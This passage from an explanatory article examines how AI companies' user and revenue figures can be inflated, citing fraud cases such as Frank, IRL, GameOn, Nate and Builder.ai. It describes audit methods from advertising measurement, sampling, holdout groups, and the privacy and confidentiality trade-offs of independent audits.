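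The invented customers cost less than half a cent each, and JPMorgan paid about $41 for each of the 4.25 million. The bank discovered the fraud when it sent a test email to 400,000 of the supposed customers. According to its lawsuit, only 28% of the messages arrived, compared with its usual 99%. The same test before the $175 million purchase could have exposed the fraud. A jury convicted Javice in March 2025, and she was sentenced that September.

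IRL raised its money in 2021. Its board investigated and concluded in 2023 that 95% of its users were automated or bots, and the company shut down. When the SEC sued the founder, Abraham Shafi, in July 2024, it instead accused him of telling investors that IRL had grown with little marketing while he hid millions of dollars spent on ads that rewarded people for downloading the app. In the terms used for assistants, the board alleged fabricated use, and the SEC alleged that bought use was hidden. Companies can legally buy users, but hiding the expense from investors may be illegal.

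Recent cases against AI companies have mostly been about revenue, customers or technology. In January 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of GameOn, which made AI chatbots for sports leagues and brands, with defrauding investors of more than $60 million. The indictment describes false revenue figures, fake bank statements and forged audit reports. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, alleging that workers in the Philippines completed by hand the purchases that his shopping app, Nate, was supposed to make automatically. Builder.ai, a British company that sold AI-assisted app building, collapsed in May 2025. According to press reports, its 2024 revenue was about $55 million, while it had led its lenders to expect $220 million.

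Customer lists are also easy to inflate. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that the AI sales startup 11x, which said it was approaching $10 million in annual recurring revenue, had displayed the logos of companies that weren't its customers. One of them, ZoomInfo, had only run a trial.

None of these companies makes a leading assistant. GameOn's alleged forgeries show that a document labelled "audited" is useful to investors only if they get it directly from the auditor.

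### Independent checks

Advertisers faced this problem long before AI. American publishers used to exaggerate their circulation, and in 1914 advertisers, agencies and publishers set up a bureau to audit the figures. It still exists as the Alliance for Audited Media. The Media Rating Council, an industry body that grew out of congressional hearings on broadcast ratings in the 1960s, accredits the firms that measure audiences.

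The council's standards divide *invalid traffic*, meaning views that shouldn't count, into two kinds. General invalid traffic includes bots that identify themselves and visits from known data centres, which a measurement firm can remove with lists and simple filters. Sophisticated invalid traffic includes bots that imitate people, hijacked devices and rewarded activity meant to manipulate the measurement. Finding it takes more analysis, and often human review. For AI assistants, simple filters would remove a scraper that identifies itself from the user count, while paid sign-ups would fall under sophisticated invalid traffic.

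Pressure from advertisers can push a company to accept an audit. Facebook admitted in 2016 that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos by 60% to 80%, because it had left out everyone who watched for less than three seconds. It later agreed to an audit by the council and paid $40 million to settle a lawsuit. OpenAI now sells advertisements in ChatGPT, so its advertisers have the same reason to ask for an audit.

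An auditor could check ChatGPT's count of 1.2 billion weekly users by sampling. If 150 of 1,000 counted users picked at random were duplicates or bots, the overcount would be about 15%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. ChatGPT would then have roughly 1.02 billion real weekly users, give or take 27 million. Signed-out visitors are harder to check because a cookie doesn't identify who is using the browser.

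Counting only people who prompt an assistant, rather than everyone who opens it, removes many accidental users. A company can learn more with a *holdout group*, a small random share of people who don't get a feature and are compared with everyone else. In the earlier messaging-app example, 400 of 1,000 people tapped the search bar that contained the assistant. If 360 of every 1,000 people in a holdout group tap an ordinary search bar, the assistant accounts for only 40 of the 400 taps.

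AI companies do some of this, mostly in private:

| Company | What it does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Described its counting method in a 2025 research paper | Separate totals for signed-in and signed-out users |
| Meta | Counts prompting users of Muse internally; tests models on random groups | Public figures for either |
| SpaceX | Reported Grok's users in an SEC filing | An explanation of use inside X |
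| Anthropic | Files its revenue with the SEC | Any count of Claude's users |

None of the four appears to have published an independent audit of its assistant's users. According to Faisal, Anthropic completed its listing in November, so it now has to report revenue every quarter. Revenue is a poor measure of how many people use Claude. FutureSearch estimates that Anthropic's five largest accounts produced 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

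### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

A full audit could be a burden for a startup with ten employees, but a buyer can check a sample of customers for almost nothing, as JPMorgan's email shows. A $10 million audit would cost OpenAI about 0.02% of its annual revenue of about $50 billion.

The privacy objection is partly sound. Auditors can count accounts from dates, devices and payment records, without reading anyone's messages. But to count distinct people among signed-out visitors, they would have to recognise them across browsers, which means tracking them more closely. A more accurate headline wouldn't justify identifying hundreds of millions of people. A range, such as 0.9 to 1.2 billion people, would show the uncertainty without the extra tracking.

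A careless audit could also show rivals how many users come from each country or which customers pay most, and show fraudsters the exact rules that catch them. Auditors of listed companies already see such information and must keep it confidential. A developer could show its detection rules to an auditor in private and publish only its definition of a user, the share of accounts it removed and the estimated error.
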